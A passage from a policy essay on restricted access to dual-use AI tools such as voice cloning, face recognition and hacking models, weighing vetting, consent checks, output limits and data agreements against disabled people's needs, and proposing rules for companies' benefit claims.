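| Access through a partner | Whether the applicant has the condition | A charity, hospital or university | ElevenLabs' free licences |
| Vetting of users | Identity, purpose and security | Usually the developer | Anthropic's access for biologists |
| Consent from the person imitated | Whether the speaker agreed | Software, or staff who read documents | OpenAI's Custom Voices |
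| Limits on output | What the product may tell or give the user | The developer | Be My AI, which describes faces without naming people |
| Processing on the device | Nothing about later use | Nobody | Apple's Personal Voice |
| Data-use agreement | The researcher's stated purpose | A review committee, or nobody | The licence planned for AudioCALM |

Access through a partner can depend on where a person lives. Bridging Voice can give ElevenLabs licences only to people with ALS who live in the United States. The International Alliance of ALS/MND Associations' *How To Apply for the ElevenLabs Impact Program* (2026) lists another partner, UCL, which accepts applications from any country, for any condition that has permanently changed or removed a person's speech. Applicants email UCL evidence of their condition and usually get a decision within a day or two.

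They must also name a speech therapist or another health professional. That is hard to do in Kenya, which has few speech therapists. *Speech-language therapy in Kenya* (Shah, Krüger and colleagues, 2026) reports that the therapists' association had 28 members for about 53 million people, and that South Africa has nearly 90 times as many per head. The paper's survey shows that the true Kenyan number is higher, since membership is voluntary and 46 therapists responded. But more than three-quarters of them worked in Nairobi, and about half didn't usually speak the same language as their clients. Government figures imply that over 100,000 Kenyans have a communication impairment. Kenya also has no public register of speech therapists, so a foreign company would struggle to confirm that the person named on the form is a speech therapist.

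Partner access can also leak. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that members of a private online forum got into Mythos Preview, Anthropic's hacking-capable model, on the day the company announced it for selected partners. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026), and the group was reportedly not using the model for attacks. Anthropic said it was investigating. A leak from a hospital's voice programme would matter much less, because the intruder could buy a similar tool elsewhere. If a model can hack or help design a virus, one careless contractor could defeat the purpose of limiting it to partners.

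Vetting individuals requires them to prove something about themselves. *Accessibility Considerations in the Development of an AI Action Plan* (2025), a response to a White House request for comments, notes that the Americans with Disabilities Act doesn't require a diagnosis. The act also covers people whom others treat as disabled. A company that insists on a doctor's letter is therefore stricter than the law, and it turns away anyone who can't get an appointment. The response also warns that a leak of disability information is permanent, and that others could use the information to deny someone a job or a home.

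Proving eligibility also takes work. *Cripping AI* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses "crip labor" to describe the often unseen effort disabled people make to get by in a world designed for others. "Crip" comes from a slur that some disabled people have reclaimed. One example is AI systems that adapt to a disabled user only after that person has supplied recordings or images. A patient who has to find old tapes, a doctor's letter and a therapist's email address is doing the same kind of work while ill.

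Vetting organisations spares individuals from being vetted themselves. Since June 2022 Microsoft has required customers to apply before they can use its tools for identifying faces or speakers, or the full version of its custom voices. But an organisation that passes may still be unable to use the access it receives. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026), a chemist, describes receiving an AI workspace with 25 seats for a research team. The university required staff to consult its IT department before acquiring even free AI tools, so Lavinda filed a request. It generated an automatic ticket but had received no substantive reply after 18 days. The company that provided the workspace could count those seats as access for science even though the team didn't have permission to use them.

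A consent check protects the owner of the voice, whoever the user is, without requiring medical papers. OpenAI's spoken sentence excludes people who can't speak, and a spoken check can also reject people who are still able to. ElevenLabs' *What can I do if I failed to verify my Professional Voice* tells users to make sure their microphone recording sounds similar to the audio they uploaded, which may be impossible once an illness has changed their speech. Users who run out of attempts can wait 24 hours and try again, or contact support. Otherwise they need the company's manual check, which relies on documents, according to ElevenLabs' *Request PVC manual verification*.

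Bridging Voice advises people to make a voice clone while they still speak clearly, because verification then takes fewer steps. Clinics could also record the consent sentence at diagnosis and store it with the banked voice. No company seems to have promised to accept a sentence recorded years earlier, but the recording would be better evidence of the patient's wishes than a relative's word.

Developers can limit what a tool outputs without checking who is using it. In 2022 Microsoft withdrew software that inferred emotion, gender, age and features such as hair from faces, but said it would keep using these abilities in accessibility products such as Seeing AI, its app for blind people. Its reasons for the withdrawal included the risk of discrimination, disagreement among experts about what an emotion is, and differences across regions and groups in how facial expressions relate to feelings.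 These problems remain when the user is blind, and a blind user has fewer ways to notice them. Microsoft could have kept the descriptions of hair and smiles in Seeing AI and dropped the guesses about feelings. Restricting the software to its own products also left other makers of apps for blind people without the same tools.

An output limit can be much tighter than that. Alexis Bogan's app speaks only in her voice. Similarly, under the most restrictive scheme in *Asymmetry by Design*, the operator of a powerful hacking model uses it to test other organisations' defences and never hands it over. ElevenLabs, by contrast, gives patients a Pro account, worth about $1,200 a year, which presumably also lets them try to clone other people's voices. It gives clinicians free accounts too, but only for demonstrating the product and supporting patients, and forbids using them to make the patients'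 voices. If clinicians could make the voice and hand over an app locked to it, patients would get only what they need. But they would have to go back to the clinic for every change, and many would rather manage their own voice.

Processing on the user's device keeps private speech away from the company. *Accessibility Considerations in the Development of an AI Action Plan* points out that people who speak through a machine may have no other way to discuss their health or read out a card number. A voice app that runs entirely on a phone has no operator, unlike telephone relay services for deaf people, whose human operators must keep calls strictly confidential. But this privacy also protects wrongdoers, since the developer can't monitor use or easily withdraw the tool. Engineers can train a model to stop working properly if someone alters its weights, but Shevlane still describes controlling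 software on other people's computers as an uphill struggle. Local processing also doesn't protect bystanders from glasses like Meta's.

Data-use agreements rely on researchers keeping their promises. In April 2026, data from UK Biobank, a large British health study, reportedly appeared in listings on commercial websites overseas. The listings didn't include participants' names. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argues from this case that reviewing researchers before they get data isn't enough, and that oversight should continue afterwards through secure computing environments, logs of what researchers do, and institutions that answer for later use. Such oversight would be especially valuable for recordings of disabled people's speech, which researchers need to make speech software understand more people. Removing the speaker's name from a recording doesn't disguise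 the voice, and anyone who obtained the recording could clone the voice.

Developers can also widen any of these designs until it covers everyone. The exception that let Be My AI describe faces seems to have become the norm for general assistants, and ElevenLabs now offers free accounts to clubs and magazines as well as to people with ALS. Widening access can be reasonable, since a developer may learn that a function is safer than it feared. But it is a mistake when nobody reassesses the risk and the developer still gives the original patients as the reason.

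### Rules for claims about benefits

Restricted schemes will achieve little if a company can justify a general release by citing a patient whom such a scheme would have served. Seven rules would make that harder. Several are based on the cases, and others are adapted from published proposals.

| Rule | Origin |
| --- | --- |
| Publish the claimed benefit with numbers | Synthesis from the cases |
| Show why a narrower alternative won't do | Synthesis from the cases |
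| Give the served group access first, and keep it | Early access adapted from *Asymmetry by Design*; keeping it is an addition |
| Involve the group's organisations in design, and pay them | Involvement from Tang and colleagues; payment is an addition |
| Report uptake | Lavinda |
| Set an expiry date | Synthesis, modelled on the three-year review of American copyright exemptions |
| Let the exception cover only the need cited | Synthesis, drawing on the limits on use that Shevlane describes |

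A company asked for numbers can quote how many people have a disease, as OpenAI did with rare diseases. The useful figure, which the benefit formula also requires, is the number of people a general release would reach but a restricted one would not. A low number should count against a general release but not against an exception, because otherwise the rule would put people with rare conditions at a disadvantage.

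Companies could also get around the demand for a comparison by choosing a weak alternative. Amazon, for example, could have compared its clone of a grandmother's voice with having no recording of her. Organisations of the people concerned should be able to name the alternative that the company has to beat.

Meta's original plan for NameTag would have satisfied a rule that required only early access, because Meta planned to offer it to blind people at a conference before releasing it to the public. Early access is useful if the company publishes what it learns and can still decide against a wider release. Keeping access matters just as much to people who have come to depend on a tool. Be My AI's testers lost face descriptions without warning, and OpenAI gave about three months' notice that it would retire some of its voices. A company can't promise to run a model forever, but it could promise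 patients a year's notice and a replacement voice that sounds the same.

Tang and colleagues argue that disabled people should help set a project's aims. At present they mostly supply training data or comment on a nearly finished system. The questions that blind people sent to sighted volunteers became a major source of training data for visual AI, but blind people had little influence over how developers built those systems. Without such influence, designers can misunderstand what users want. Many navigation systems for blind people choose the widest open path, although blind walkers use the objects along a pavement to work out where they are.

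Early involvement isn't enough by itself. OpenAI's product lead foresaw that a voice check could shut out a patient like Bogan, yet the public rules still contain no exception for such patients. A patients' organisation needs some power to delay a launch, or at least the right to publish its objections. Paying the organisation recognises its work but could make it reluctant to criticise, as could donated products. The company should therefore agree to the sum before knowing whether the organisation will approve, and should disclose it.

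The evidence on uptake comes from schemes for researchers. Lavinda examined the public terms of ten schemes, including Anthropic's programme for biologists, using two separate AI-assisted readings. Nine stated who could apply, but seven reported nothing about use or results. Lavinda proposes that schemes record how many recipients start using their access, how long that takes and whether they continue. ElevenLabs could similarly report how many of its 7,000 patients still speak through their voice clones after a year, using a short survey rather than logging what they say.

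Six of the ten schemes also didn't say how long access would last. An expiry date makes a company justify an exception again, but cutting off a patient's voice would be cruel. The date should therefore apply only to enrolling new people, and those who already rely on the tool should keep it. Renewal could be as simple as it now is for blind readers' e-book exemption.

Applied to NameTag, the last rule would let the glasses recognise friends who have agreed to it, because that is the need Meta described. The rule should limit whose voice or face the software may copy or recognise, but not what a disabled person does with the result. A patient who gets her voice back for everyday conversation should also be free to record an audiobook or argue with her bank.

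A company that applied these rules by itself would be judging its own claims. Shevlane suggests a central body that hosts models from many developers and decides who may use them, which would also help laboratories that can't afford to run their own service. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes putting regulators in charge of access, with separate tiers for learning, exploration and frontier work. Excluded groups can appeal against published rules, but the FCC's stalled exemption for disabled callers shows how slow an official process can be. It may work better if regulators require the figures and hear appeals, while charities and companies run the schemes day to day.

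### Objections to restricted access

Many disabled people resent having to prove who they are before they can use a tool. A blind person who must show a medical file to buy camera glasses, when sighted buyers don't have to, may reasonably feel like a suspect. This is a good reason to avoid checking users wherever another design will work. A consent check treats podcasters and patients alike, provided that patients who can't pass it have a manual route, and a limit on output requires no documents from anyone. Where the possible harm is small, a person's own word may be enough, as the FCC proposed for telephone calls. It wouldn't be enough for the strongest biology models, but applicants for those are mostly laboratories, which are used to inspections.

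Disability researchers also argue for open tools, because companies neglect small groups and disabled people often know best how to adapt a product to their needs. *Accessibility Considerations in the Development of an AI Action Plan* calls for open apps, interfaces, models and training data, partly to reduce costs and partly to let disabled people examine how a model treats them. With open code, for example, a powered wheelchair maker could easily add spoken commands.

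Most of this is compatible with keeping a risky model closed. Spoken commands need speech recognition software, which can't impersonate anyone. A developer can also publish the code that connects a voice to an eye-controlled keyboard while keeping the cloning model on its servers. The document itself cites accessibility tools that people without programming skills have built on ChatGPT, a closed system, though it adds that nobody has verified these tools and that they can be hard to find. Shevlane suggests that developers let outsiders retrain or study a hosted model without receiving a copy, which would help groups whose language or way of speaking the developer has ignored. The developer could still refuse access or raise its prices, so open models have a real advantage for groups that no company wants to serve.

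Some supporters of openness add that restricted access concentrates power in AI companies. Shevlane answers that publishing a model gives people the freedom to use it but no say over how others use it, and that those who already have power may gain the most. Shevlane compares this to making handcuffs more widely available, which wouldn't spread the power to make arrests. This is a good answer for face recognition, since a blind passer-by gains no control over the people who scan her. It is less convincing for a synthetic voice, because the freedom to use the model may be what a patient wants, so that she can speak without depending on a company.

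Specialised products tend to cost more because fewer people share the cost of making them, but a narrower alternative can also be part of a mass-market product. Apple includes Personal Voice in its ordinary devices at no extra charge. However, the MND Association's chart lists it in only English and Mandarin and only on Apple devices, whereas Acapela, a specialist service, advertises 25 languages and also works on Windows and Android. Patients therefore need specialist services, and it would be fair to ask companies that feature patients in their advertising to contribute to the cost.

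Restrictions on a company's model are also much less effective when anyone can download an equally good one. *Asymmetry by Design* recommends promoting access among defenders once open models match the developer's own, with monitoring where possible. Open voice-cloning models have probably reached that point. For *HEAR Who Said What*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) needed recordings of one person's words spoken in another person's voice, and used a cloning model to produce about 20,000 training clips that mix real and synthetic speech. For their test they used a different cloning model and kept a recording only if human annotators confirmed that it matched the intended speaker. We therefore can't tell from the test recordings how often cloning failed, but a university team was evidently able to clone voices in bulk.

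Companies should therefore drop any check that burdens patients but barely slows fraudsters. A live consent check is still worth keeping because it stops people who would never install a model themselves.

Restrictions last longer when a capability depends on something harder to get than the model. Naming strangers, for example, also requires an enormous collection of labelled faces. A rule that let Meta's glasses recognize only people who had agreed to it would still protect passers-by even if all the recognition software were freely available. Search services such as PimEyes already weaken that protection, though they take more effort to use than glasses would.
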